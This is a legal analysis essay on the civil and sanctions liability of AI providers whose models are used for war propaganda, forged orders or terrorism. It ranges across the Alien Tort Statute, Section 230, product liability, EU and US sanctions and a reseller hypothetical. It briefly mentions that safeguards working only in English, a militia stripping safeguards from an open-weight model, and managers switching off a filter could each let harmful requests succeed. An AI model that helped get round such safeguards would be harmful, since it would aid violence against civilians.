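For decades, foreign victims of atrocities who sued in the United States relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear a foreigner's claim for a wrong that violates international law. The Supreme Court barred almost all such claims on 23 June 2026, in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*.

The plaintiffs practise Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government has persecuted since 1999. They alleged that Cisco, an American technology company, designed a surveillance system that Chinese officials used to identify practitioners, whom they then arrested and tortured. According to the complaint, Cisco's brochures in China advertised its products as useful in the campaign against Falun Gong, and engineers in San Jose, California, kept supporting and upgrading the system. No court has decided whether these allegations are true.

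The US Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that judges may not create new rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute. The statute gives courts jurisdiction but does not list the wrongs people can sue over. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Court had left judges a little room to recognise claims based on firmly established international rules. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that suits about atrocities abroad inevitably involve foreign policy, and that only Congress should decide who can sue. Victims who cannot sue over a violation also cannot sue someone for helping to commit it. The Court kept three claims that lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century: piracy, offences against ambassadors and violations of safe conducts.

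The Court also held, by eight votes to one, that the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 does not cover aiding and abetting. The Act allows claims against an individual who "subjects" someone to torture under a foreign government's authority. An executive who only helps with torture therefore cannot be liable under the Act, although a commander who orders it still can be, as Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Further Limits Liability Under the ATS and TVPA* points out.

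Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented from both holdings, and Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined her on the Alien Tort Statute. She accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. She also denied that such suits always harm foreign relations, pointing out that the US government had condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong and that China had not objected to the case. She cited a study that found only 300 suits under the statute up to 2022, of which 52 succeeded.

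Sotomayor has the better argument on foreign policy, because judges could have dismissed the few suits that endangered it. But the majority's rule is now law, and it matters a great deal for AI companies. As White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* recounts, earlier rulings had already excluded foreign corporations and claims with too little connection to the United States. The defendants still at risk were mainly American companies that did the relevant work at home, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do.

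A lawyer might argue that a fake evacuation notice falls under the surviving claim for violating safe conducts, which were official promises of safe passage. That argument would probably fail because the historical wrong was breaking a genuine promise, and a forger has no authority to make one.

### The anti-terrorism statute

In 2016, Congress amended the Anti-Terrorism Act to expressly allow victims to sue people who aid terrorism. Only US nationals can sue, and for an aiding-and-abetting claim, a group on the US list of foreign terrorist organisations must have committed, planned or authorised the attack. The U.S. Code's *§ 2336. Other limitations* also bars claims for injuries caused by an act of war, which includes armed conflict between nations. The *Anti-Terrorism Clarification Act of 2018* stops listed terrorist groups from counting as a "military force" for this purpose. An American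 wounded by a listed militia might therefore have a claim, but neither an American nor a Ukrainian wounded by a Russian missile in Ukraine would.

The leading case arose from a 2017 attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul, in which a gunman acting for Islamic State killed 39 people. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, alleging that the companies knew Islamic State was using their services to recruit and raise money and did too little to stop it.

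The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). It held that aiding and abetting means conscious, voluntary and culpable participation in someone else's wrongdoing. The companies had given Islamic State no special treatment, and the family had not linked the group's use of the platforms to the nightclub attack. The Court compared the platforms to email and mobile phones. It added that the family had identified no duty requiring companies to cut off customers after discovering that those customers were using the service for illicit ends.

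A federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result in January 2026 on very different facts. In *Atchley v. AstraZeneca UK Limited*, Judge Pillard (2026) considered allegations that medical companies had bribed the militia Jaysh al-Mahdi while it controlled Iraq's health ministry. The plaintiffs say the bribes were typically 20 per cent of a contract's price and the companies knew the money paid for attacks on Americans. Pillard found the alleged conduct far from ordinary business and let the case continue.

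Courts still want plaintiffs to show a link to particular attacks. In March 2026, a court in New York dismissed a claim against the cryptocurrency exchange Binance because the plaintiffs had not shown one (Fisch, Junck and colleagues, 2026, *Litigation Under the Antiterrorism Act*).

If a listed militia uses a chatbot without the provider noticing, the provider is in much the same position as Twitter. The comparison with email is weaker, because an email service does not write its users' messages, but the victim would still have to connect the chatbot's message to an attack. Managers who knowingly leave a militia's account open are more exposed, though they could cite the Court's remark about cutting off customers. If they also switched off a filter so that the militia's requests would succeed, the case would look much more like *Atchley*.

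### Ordinary tort claims and the BNP Paribas verdict

Victims who cannot use either statute can bring an ordinary tort claim, such as negligence or wrongful death. An American court can hear a claim about harm abroad, and may decide it under foreign law, because a claim follows the wrongdoer wherever he goes. Just Security's *Seeking Justice the Day After SCOTUS Killed the Alien Tort Statute* traces this idea to a 1774 English case. In 2024 a Florida jury ordered the banana company Chiquita to pay $38 million under Colombian law for enabling atrocities in Colombia. Chiquita has appealed.

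In the most important recent example, a federal jury in New York found the French bank BNP Paribas liable in October 2025 for helping Sudan's government commit human rights violations between 1997 and 2011 by handling its banking transactions. The jury awarded three refugees a total of $20.75 million. The plaintiffs had sued under state tort law, but the court applied Swiss law because the bank's Geneva branch had carried out the transactions (Hon, 2026, *Kashef v. BNP Paribas*). The bank had pleaded guilty in 2014 to violating US sanctions on Sudan and other countries.

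In *Sudan Litigation* (2025), BNP Paribas argues that it provided routine services for trade in goods such as cotton and oil, that these services were lawful in Switzerland, and that it did not cause the refugees' injuries. The trial judge upheld the verdict in January 2026, and the bank appealed. The Swiss and US governments have filed briefs supporting the bank. ECCHR (2026), a human rights organisation that supports the refugees, says the wider case covers more than 20,000 people, but the verdict covers only three.

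If the verdict survives, it will help people suing AI companies, because the jury accepted that an ordinary commercial service to a government can contribute to that government's violence. A provider that wrote a regime's propaganda for years under contract would be a plausible defendant. However, the court in such a case could make a different choice of law. If the provider made its decisions and kept its servers in California, the two sides would probably argue over whether to apply Californian law or the law of the country at war.

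A victim suing for negligence must also show that the company owed them a duty of care. American tort law generally imposes no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crimes. Two groups of lawsuits about shootings are now testing that rule against OpenAI.

One lawsuit concerns Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, where a ChatGPT user killed eight people in February 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attack. OpenAI replies that it does not have the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person, and that ChatGPT refused the user's prompts more than 1,800 times. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI makes a similar defence in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University,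 saying it could not have known what the attacker planned.

The refusals are evidence that the safeguards often worked, but they also mean OpenAI's systems had registered many warning signs about one person. If courts recognise a duty to warn, that duty will probably be easier to apply to a forged dossier that names a man as a militant than to a broadcast against a whole minority, because the dossier identifies who is in danger.

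### Section 230 and text written by a model

Section 230, which defeated the Rohingya plaintiffs' claims against Meta, covers only information from "another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. To use this defense, an AI company has to argue that somebody else created its model's output.

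The provider can argue that the user supplied the idea and that the model drew on other people's text. Collin Walke, a privacy lawyer quoted by Fortune (2025), expects courts to extend Section 230 as far as they can, and notes that some have protected companies whose algorithms are "content neutral". The provider could also use the test from the Meta case, which asks whether the company contributed to what makes the content unlawful. For example, if an officer requests a leaflet telling prisoners that they will be shot, the provider can argue that the threat came from the officer.

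The opposing argument is that the model generates the wording itself. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* cites law professor Eugene Volokh, who observes that people also build sentences from words they have met before and are still responsible for the result. Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees that it does not protect AI output. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to settle the question by excluding AI output from its protection, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill.

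No appeals court appears to have ruled on text from a chatbot. The closest recent decision is *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about Facebook advertisements. In March 2026, a federal court in California refused to apply Section 230 because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the ads' wording. The plaintiffs still lost because the court later held that federal securities law pre-empted their claims, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. In 2024 the same court had protected X when it used AI to moderate posts, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*. The decisions are compatible because Meta's AI allegedly helped write the content, while X's only sorted it.

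The statute's wording favours the victims when a model composes something new, because it is enough for the company to be responsible "in part" for the content. The company's position is stronger when the model only corrects the spelling in an officer's own leaflet. Translation falls in between, because the message is the officer's but the model produces every word in the new language.

### Defective products and free speech

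Another way around Section 230 is to sue over a product's design rather than its content. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found social media companies liable in negligence for addictive features that had harmed a user's mental health. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about child safety. In *What jury verdicts against Meta and YouTube mean for tech companies’ accountability*, Batt (2026) expects the approach to spread to other technologies. Her organisation, Tech Justice Law, has sued AI companies over suicides, delusions and a fatal overdose that it blames on chatbot design.

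In one of the first chatbot cases, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

A war victim could argue that a model was defective because its safeguards worked in English but failed in the language of the conflict. That is a fairly good design-defect claim if the provider could have cheaply translated each request and checked the translation for harmful content. But most of the people harmed in the chatbot suits were users of the product, whereas a villager killed by a militia never used it, and the militia got the script it asked for. With an open-weight model, the provider can also argue that the militia removed the safeguards itself.

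Providers also rely on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to punish speech, including through civil damages. They can argue that a model's output is their own speech or that users have a right to receive it. In *Garcia*, the judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a victim's widow opposing the First Amendment defence in the Florida State University case.

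Even if the output is speech, the First Amendment does not protect all of it. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state can punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Few providers intend that. *Rice v. Paladin* (1997) is a better precedent for victims. In that case, an appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer had followed it. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help criminals. A provider would not concede this, so the First Amendment would be a serious defence in a suit over general propaganda, though a weak one in a suit over a death threat to a prisoner or a forged military order.

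### Suing in Europe

Section 230 does not apply in European courts, which will generally hear a claim against a company based in their own country even if the harm occurred abroad. But most of the leading providers are American, so the claimant may have to sue a local subsidiary and show that it played some part in the harm. Courts in the EU and the UK also usually apply the law of the place where the injury occurred, so a judge in London might have to apply Sudanese law to a claim about a massacre in Sudan.

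In England, the Supreme Court allowed Zambian villagers to sue the mining company Vedanta in 2019, and Nigerian communities to sue Shell in 2021, over pollution linked to the companies' subsidiaries. In November 2025, the High Court found the mining company BHP liable under Brazilian law for the collapse of a dam. These cases all involved a company's own group or joint venture, and it is harder to sue a company over what its customer did. Where English law applies, *Sea Shepherd v. Fish & Fish* (2015) requires a company that helped a wrongdoer to have acted under a common design with them. A contractor that builds a propaganda system for a militia might meet that test, but a provider that sells the militia a subscription probably would not.

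Dutch courts have also heard claims about foreign harm, and Dutch law lets organisations seek damages for large groups of victims. In 2021 judges in The Hague held Shell's Nigerian subsidiary liable for oil leaks. But in 2022 another court in The Hague rejected a claim by the widows of executed Nigerian activists because they had not proved that Shell was involved in bribing witnesses. Claimants who cannot obtain an AI provider's logs could also lose for lack of proof.

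German law makes a person who intentionally helps with a tort jointly liable for it, but intent is a high standard for victims to meet against a general-purpose provider. German courts may be more useful for stopping false statements. In September 2025, a Hamburg court issued an injunction against xAI over a false claim that Grok had made about the campaign group Campact, and treated the claim as the company's own. Someone whom a public chatbot falsely called a militant could seek a similar order before anyone acted on the claim.

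The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software and AI systems. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to prove negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where proving it would be excessively difficult. The damage can include death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm.

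The Directive has important limits for war victims. It covers defective products but not the content of information, so a company could argue that a hateful script is information and therefore not covered. The Directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects some open-weight developers. If the victim lives outside the EU, a different country's law will often apply under choice-of-law rules. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

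### Proving that the text caused the harm

In all these legal systems, a victim seeking compensation must connect the provider's conduct to the injury. Suppose a militia broadcasts an AI-written call to attack a village, and its fighters kill a farmer there. His family must identify the model, which may not be possible from the script alone. They must also show that the killers heard the broadcast and that it affected what they did. The provider will also argue that the killers' own decision broke the chain of causation, although courts may reject this if the violence was foreseeable.

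Experiments show that AI can persuade people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations measure what people did, not just what they said they believed.

How much a chatbot changes people's political views depends heavily on how it tries to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

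A victim's lawyer would cite the 21-point figure, and a provider's lawyer would cite the 1-point figure. Neither transfers easily to a war. The effect could be smaller than in an experiment, because killing a neighbour is very different from giving money or changing one's mind about economic policy, and a radio script or a post is not a conversation. It could also be larger, because people in a war may be frightened, armed and cut off from other news.

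Even a perfect experiment would measure only an average effect. Researchers can compare a group that received the message with one that did not, but they cannot observe what a particular person would have done without it. An average shift of 21 points could come from many people moving a little or a few people moving a lot.

Suppose 100 men would have attacked the village without the broadcast, and 150 attacked after hearing it. If the broadcast discouraged nobody, 50 of the 150 joined because of it, so the chance that any given attacker did so is one in three. A court that requires the farmer's family to show that his attacker more likely than not joined because of the broadcast would reject a claim based on those numbers alone. In general, if *a* people would attack without the message and *b* attack with it, the message accounts for (*b* − *a*)/*b* of the attackers. That share exceeds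 one half only if the message more than doubles the number of attackers.

The best-known estimate from a real atrocity falls well short of this. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared Rwandan villages with better and worse reception of the radio station RTLM during the 1994 genocide. He attributed about 10 per cent of participation in the violence, or roughly 51,000 perpetrators, to its broadcasts. That is a large effect, but a perpetrator chosen at random would probably have taken part without them. The share attributable to the broadcasts would be higher in villages with good reception.

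The farmer's family would need evidence about this particular attack. That evidence might be a fighter's testimony, or signs that the attackers repeated a false story that appeared only in the script. The family could also argue that the militia would not have attacked without the extra men, in which case it would not matter which fighter killed the farmer.

Causation is much easier to prove when a text gives people a false fact to act on. If a family took a road because a fake evacuation notice listed it as safe, and shelling killed some of them there, the survivors can explain why they took it. If soldiers arrested and killed a man whose name appeared in a forged intelligence report, their orders may cite the report. In either case, a court does not need to estimate how persuasive the model's text was.

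## What do sanctions forbid an AI provider to supply?

Authorities enforcing sanctions avoid most of the problems of proof that defeat civil claims, because the supply itself is the violation. They do not need to find a victim or trace a death to a message.

The sanctions that matter most to an AI provider are asset freezes and service bans. An asset freeze blocks the property of a named person or organisation and bars others from making money or economic resources available to them. A service ban applies to a whole country or its government and forbids supplying certain services to customers there, even if no list names them. A provider has to know who its customer is to obey an asset freeze, while obeying a service ban mostly requires knowing where the customer is based.

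### The EU ban on AI services

On 23 October 2025 the EU added AI to the services that Article 5n of Regulation 833/2014 bans for Russia. According to Crowell & Moring's *EU Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2025), the ban took effect on 25 November 2025. The European Commission's *EU adopts 19th package of sanctions against Russia* (2025) says the ban is meant to block Russian access to advanced digital capabilities within the EU.

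The ban covers "access to models or to platforms for their training, fine-tuning and inference". Inference means running a trained model to produce an output. The European Commission's guidance of 22 January, *Provision of Services* (2026), divides this access into two categories. In the first, a provider hosts a model and lets a customer use it, for example to write text, make videos, translate or transcribe speech. In the second, a company supplies the computing infrastructure and tools that a customer needs to train, adapt or run its own model. Squire Patton Boggs' *EU Sanctions Update* (2026) adds that the ban applies whether access is provided through an API, a cloud platform or another technical route.

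The ban applies to content on any subject. A provider bound by EU law may not translate a football report for a Moscow newspaper or write its war coverage.

Providers may not supply the service to the Russian government or to companies and other bodies established in Russia, including their foreign branches. A subsidiary incorporated in another country may buy the service, unless it is really for the benefit of the Russian parent. The ban does not cover private individuals in Russia. This exemption helps ordinary users such as students, but it also lets a propagandist sign up under his own name. If he uses the account for his employer's work, the provider is arguably serving the employer indirectly, though it may have no way of noticing.

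Offering the model for free probably doesn't exempt the provider from sanctions. The European Commission treats unpaid legal advice to Russian companies as generally prohibited, and the same reasoning would apply to a free chatbot.

The rules are stricter for the Russian government. Any service to it that isn't already banned needs prior authorisation, so an EU company would need permission to host an ordinary website for the Russian defence ministry. The Commission counts embassies as part of the government and utilities as a service.

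National authorities can authorise AI services for purposes that include humanitarian work, civil society activities that directly promote democracy or human rights in Russia, and Russian nationals' contributions to international open-source projects. They can also authorise services for the exclusive use of Russian companies owned or controlled by businesses from the EU or partner countries. The provider must apply first, and a permit is valid only in the member state that issued it. A human rights group in Moscow might qualify, but a state broadcaster almost certainly would not.

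The EU adopted a parallel ban for Belarus on the same day. Hughes Hubbard's *European Union Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia* describes the same restrictions on AI services to Belarusian entities and a prior authorisation requirement for services to the Belarusian government. DLA Piper's *20th package of EU sanctions against Russia* (2026) reports that the EU later extended its ban on services to Russia to cover managed cybersecurity, and did the same for Belarus.

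Article 5n also affects contractors who run influence campaigns, because since June 2022 it has banned public relations services to the same Russian customers. The European Commission reads the ban as covering work on a client's public image, and says it could also cover lobbying, including communication campaigns. A Paris agency that used a chatbot to write such a campaign for a Russian ministry would violate the ban even if the chatbot's provider did not know who the client was.

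### EU asset freezes for information manipulation

In October 2024 the EU created a separate sanctions regime for people and organisations involved in Russia's "hybrid" activities, which include information manipulation and sabotage. It has since extended the regime to 9 October 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Russia's hybrid activities* (2026).

The largest recent group of listings for information manipulation came on 16 November 2026. The Council of the EU's *Russia's FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026) records that the EU sanctioned 30 individuals and two entities that day. The entities were a hacker group and the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company that, the EU says, runs large propaganda projects under the direction of Russia's Presidential Administration. Of the 30 individuals, 24 were agency staff. The Brussels Times' *EU sanctions target Moscow-linked propaganda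 agency, hacker group* (2026) puts the total under the regime at 111 individuals and 21 entities.

Some people on the list have called for violence. The EEAS's *Russian hybrid threats*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, reports that the broadcaster Sergey Klyuchenkov repeatedly urged further violence in Ukraine, including against civilians. But the EU can also list someone whose propaganda breaks no rule of humanitarian law. It has a second, much longer list for actions against Ukraine's territorial integrity, and it added eight war propagandists to that list in July 2026. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the 21st package of sanctions against Russia* says that list has almost 3,000 names.

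An EU listing forbids others to make funds or economic resources available to the listed person, but it does not expressly forbid every service. EU law defines economic resources as assets that someone could use to obtain money, goods or services. Prepaid credits that the listed person could resell would probably qualify. A single paragraph of generated text is a harder case, though a propagandist who sells his articles could turn it into money. The listed person's own funds are also frozen, so a paid subscription is unlawful even if the text is not an economic resource.

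This uncertainty hardly matters for the Social Design Agency, because Article 5n already bans providing AI services to any company in Russia. It matters more for the agency's 24 listed employees, since Article 5n doesn't cover private individuals. The asset freeze is the main EU restriction that applies to their personal accounts.

### What a provider must know under EU law

EU sanctions regulations protect a company that did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was violating them. This defence covers a provider deceived by convincing false documents, but not one that ignored an obvious warning, even if nobody at the company realised it was violating sanctions.

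A directive adopted in April 2024 requires EU countries to make intentional sanctions violations a crime, including supplying banned services and breaching asset freezes. Many countries missed the May 2025 deadline to put it into national law. Individuals can go to prison, and for the more serious offences by companies, the maximum fine must be at least 5 per cent of worldwide turnover or €40 million.

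States may exempt violations worth less than €10,000 from criminal law, which could exempt many chatbot subscriptions. One account at €20 a month would take more than 40 years to reach that amount. A propaganda office with 100 such accounts would reach it in five months if the authorities treated the accounts as linked. A violation below the threshold is still unlawful, and a national authority may be able to impose an administrative penalty.

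### US blocking and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise

In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most sanctions. On 31 December 2024 it imposed sanctions on a Russian organisation that had used generative AI, according to the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*.

The Center for Geopolitical Expertise is a Moscow organisation founded by the nationalist writer Aleksandr Dugin, who was already under US sanctions. According to the Treasury, its staff worked directly with a GRU (Russian military intelligence) unit that oversees sabotage, political interference and cyberwarfare. A GRU officer directed the centre's head, Valery Korovin, and other staff to run influence operations against the 2024 US presidential election.

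The staff used generative AI to write false stories quickly. They then spread them across at least 100 websites that imitated real news outlets, so that the stories appeared to confirm one another. They also manipulated a video to make baseless accusations against a vice-presidential candidate.

The centre had built its own server to run the AI tools because foreign hosting services would have blocked its work. The GRU helped pay for the server, the websites and the rent of the apartment that housed the server, and some of its money went to facilitators in the United States. The Treasury did not name the models or accuse their developers of anything.

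On the same day, the Treasury listed Iran's Cognitive Design Production Center, a subsidiary of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The subsidiary had planned operations since at least 2023 to inflame political tensions among American voters. The Treasury listed it because it belonged to or acted for the Guards, and did not say that it had used AI. The Treasury listed the Russian centre and Korovin for foreign interference in the election, and also listed the centre for acting for the GRU.

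These were election operations, but a listed military propaganda unit would face the same consequences. US persons must block any of the unit's property they hold and report it to OFAC. They may not supply the unit with funds, goods or services without a licence or an exemption. Because the rule explicitly covers services, a US provider cannot avoid it by arguing, as an EU provider might, that access to a model is not an asset.

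A company is also blocked if blocked persons, individually or together, own 50 per cent or more of it, even if it is not on any list. Foreigners can break US sanctions too, for example by causing a US company to violate them.

OFAC can impose a civil penalty without proving that the company knew about the violation or was careless. In 2025 the maximum for most programmes was $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. In practice, OFAC considers what managers knew, how good the company's checks were and whether it reported itself. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation and include up to 20 years in prison.

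Liability without fault is harsh on a company deceived by a customer, but it gives providers a reason to look for sanctioned users, whereas a rule based purely on knowledge can reward them for not looking. The EU's "reasonable cause to suspect" test is probably fairer, but investigators must prove more.

In Britain, breaching an asset freeze is generally a crime only if the provider knew or had reasonable cause to suspect the facts that made it a breach, but since 2022 the Treasury has been able to impose civil penalties without proving either. Britain also bans the supply of several business services to Russia, including IT consultancy, but does not appear to have an AI ban as broad as the EU's.

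### Is a model's output "informational material"?

Congress has limited the president's power to restrict the flow of information. The Berman Amendment of 1988, which Congress widened in 1994, exempts "information or informational materials" in any format from most sanctions. Its examples include publications, films, photographs and news feeds. An American publisher can therefore sell an existing novel to a reader in Iran.

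A provider could argue that a chatbot's answer is information in an electronic format, and so falls under the exemption for informational materials in US sanctions law. In 2020, two federal judges relied on this exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, because the app carries users' videos and other expression. A script written by a model looks much like the material Congress wanted to protect.

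OFAC's regulations limit the exemption for informational materials to work that was "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, and they exclude substantive alteration or enhancement of existing work. A hosted model creates each answer after the customer's request arrives, so its output may fall outside the exemption. In 2011 a federal appeals court accepted OFAC's interpretation when it upheld the conviction of Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer who had marketed software and expertise to Iranian companies. However, the court deferred to the agency, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference.

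In an earlier dispute, OFAC told an American engineering institute in 2003 that correcting the grammar and structure of Iranian authors' papers could be a banned service. OFAC retreated in 2004 and, after publishers sued, issued a licence for ordinary publishing activities. That licence was not meant for governments seeking help with propaganda, but the dispute shows how hard it is to separate information from the work of improving it.

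OFAC's reading is more convincing for a hosted model that writes propaganda to order, because the customer is buying a writing service, as it would from a speechwriter. The exemption for informational material fits an open-weight model better, because the file exists before anyone downloads it, though the provider would still have to show that a model qualifies and is not just software. No court appears to have decided either question. A provider fined by OFAC could also argue that it had no fair notice of the rule. ExxonMobil won on that argument in 2019, in a case about contracts signed by a sanctioned Russian executive.

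### Material support for terrorist organisations

Knowingly providing "material support or resources" to a foreign terrorist organisation on the State Department's list is a separate US crime, and the informational materials exemption doesn't limit it. Support includes services, training and expert advice. The penalty is up to 20 years in prison, or up to life if someone dies as a result. Prosecutors must prove that the accused knew that the organisation was listed or that it engaged in terrorism, but they don't have to prove that the accused intended to further its violence.

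The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The plaintiffs wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) to use international law to settle disputes peacefully, and to help it petition the United Nations. They argued that banning this help violated their right to free speech. The majority replied that even peaceful help could free resources for violence and give a group legitimacy. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the dissenters, thought the government had not shown that teaching peaceful advocacy would have these effects.

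The judgment protects independent speech. An American may praise the PKK in a newspaper, but may not provide a service to the group in coordination with it or under its direction. Hosting a model that writes what a listed group requests is much closer to providing such a service. On the majority's reasoning, managers who knowingly let the group use a model could commit the same crime whether the group used it to draft threats or a ceasefire proposal.

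Supplying a listed terrorist group is much easier to prove than complicity in an atrocity, because the prosecutor does not have to identify an attack that the model assisted. If the militia in the flagged-account example were on the terrorist list, the managers who kept serving it would have little defence, and the content of the radio scripts would hardly matter.

The Revolutionary Guards have been on the terrorist list since 2019, so the crime could also apply to a provider that knowingly served one of their propaganda offices. It would not apply to a provider that served the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, because neither the centre nor the GRU appears to be on that list.

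### A Moscow media firm and a reseller in Dubai

A Californian AI company runs a model on servers in the United States. Its Irish subsidiary signs the contracts with customers outside the Americas. One customer, a reseller in Dubai, puts its own interface on the model and sells access to others. From January, a media firm in Moscow pays the reseller €1,500 a month and uses the model to write posts praising the Russian army. The posts do not threaten anyone or misstate where civilians will be safe, so they do not break humanitarian law.

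The Moscow media firm's access is probably prohibited from the first day, because the firm is established in Russia and EU law binds the Irish subsidiary. Article 5n forbids indirect supply, which the European Commission warns could include serving Russian entities through subsidiaries in other countries. Supply through a reseller should be treated the same way, since otherwise a provider could escape the ban by adding an intermediary.

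The Irish subsidiary's liability depends on what it knew or had reason to suspect. If the reseller claimed to serve only hotels in the Gulf, and its traffic gave no sign of anything else, the subsidiary has a good defence. The defence is much weaker if the reseller's public website was in Russian and took payment in roubles. Before signing, the subsidiary could have looked at the website, asked where the reseller's customers were and written a ban on Russian business users into the contract. The ban alone would not be enough to protect the subsidiary if its sales team had already seen the website.

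In March the safety team notices prompts that name the media firm and give its Moscow address. The subsidiary now has at least reasonable cause to suspect a violation. It could suspend the reseller or demand that the reseller cut off the firm. If managers confirm the customer's identity and continue the service, the violation becomes intentional. At €1,500 a month, the value of the continued supply would pass the €10,000 threshold in the seventh month.

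Under US law, the answer depends on who owns the media firm. The United States bans some services to Russia, including certain IT support, but has no general ban on selling AI access to Russian companies. If neither the firm nor its owners are on a US sanctions list, the California company may not have violated US sanctions, even though its Irish subsidiary has broken EU law.

Suppose instead that two men on the US list own 30 and 25 per cent of the firm. Together they own 55 per cent, so the firm is blocked. The Californian company has been providing it with a service since January and could face a civil penalty for those first months, even though nobody there had heard of the firm. The company's ignorance and the quality of its checks would affect the size of the penalty. The reseller could be liable too, for causing a US company to violate sanctions.

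Conversely, if a man on both the EU and US lists owns 40 per cent of the firm but appoints most of its board, the US ownership rule does not block the firm, but his EU asset freeze would cover it, in addition to the services ban. The EU also considers control, and Crowell & Moring explain that the right to appoint a majority of the board is one of its tests.

Whether sanctions forbid a service does not depend on how many people read the resulting posts. A prosecutor trying to connect those posts to a war crime, however, would have no case if only three people had read them.

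### Enforcement against AI providers

No authority appears to have penalised an AI provider for supplying a model in breach of sanctions, but the companies' own reports describe some possible breaches. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had closed accounts linked to Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign that copied the websites of Western news outlets. The Social Design Agency, which the EU and the United States had already sanctioned, was behind the campaign. OpenAI did not say who held the accounts, so it is unclear whether it had served the agency itself.

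The Iranian accounts that Anthropic closed in 2026 raise a similar question. US sanctions ban most services to people in Iran. A licence allows some internet communication tools, but the US Treasury last widened it substantially in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. The licence is also unlikely to cover a propaganda office of the Revolutionary Guards. The users concealed their location, which would reduce any penalty for Anthropic but would not by itself rule one out.

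OFAC may think that punishing companies for abuse they found and stopped would discourage them from looking. The sums involved are also small. But a provider's lawyers could reasonably worry about a public report that names a sanctioned customer, because the report is evidence of a violation as well as of good monitoring. Reporting the matter to OFAC before publishing would normally reduce any penalty.

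The most useful precedent is a 2023 settlement over ordinary software, in which Microsoft agreed to pay OFAC almost $3 million for 1,339 apparent violations, mostly involving blocked Russian companies or people in Crimea. Microsoft had sold many of the licences through resellers and often did not know who the final customer was. Its screening also missed some names in Cyrillic and some companies owned by blocked persons. OFAC accepted that the violations were not egregious and that Microsoft had reported them itself. Since then, AI providers that sell through resellers have had clear warning that they need to ask about the resellers' customers.

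### Where sanctions fail

Sanctions follow a government's foreign policy, not the law of war. The United Arab Emirates, the likely sponsor of the Sudan operation, and Israel, the likely sponsor of PRISONBREAK, are under no EU or US service ban like the one on Russia. So a provider could usually serve either country's agencies without breaching sanctions, whatever those agencies planned to publish.

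A government can take years to list the people who work for a hostile organisation. The EU first sanctioned the Social Design Agency in 2023 but did not list 24 of its employees until November 2026. By then Britain had sanctioned 22 of them (Martin, 2026, *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor*). Until the EU listed them, the employees' personal accounts fell outside both Article 5n and the asset freeze, unless they were using the accounts for the agency.

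A sanctions listing is also of limited use if a provider can't identify the people on it. The Insider's *Half of the Russians in new EU sanctions package* (2026) reports that of the 30 individuals listed that November, 29 were listed without a passport number and 16 without a date of birth. One entry gives little more than the name Elena Grigoryeva and her employer. Russia's business registry alone has 279 active and 1,082 inactive sole traders with that name. A provider that blocked every Elena Grigoryeva would shut out many innocent people, and the sanctioned one could still sign up with a nickname and a new email address.

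The lists also grow quickly. In October 2026 the EU added about 1,600 people and organisations at once, as Meduza's *EU approves largest expansion of sanctions list against Russia* (2026) reports. A bank can compare a new list with customers whose passports it has checked, but a chatbot company may have only an email address and a payment card, or just an email address for free accounts.

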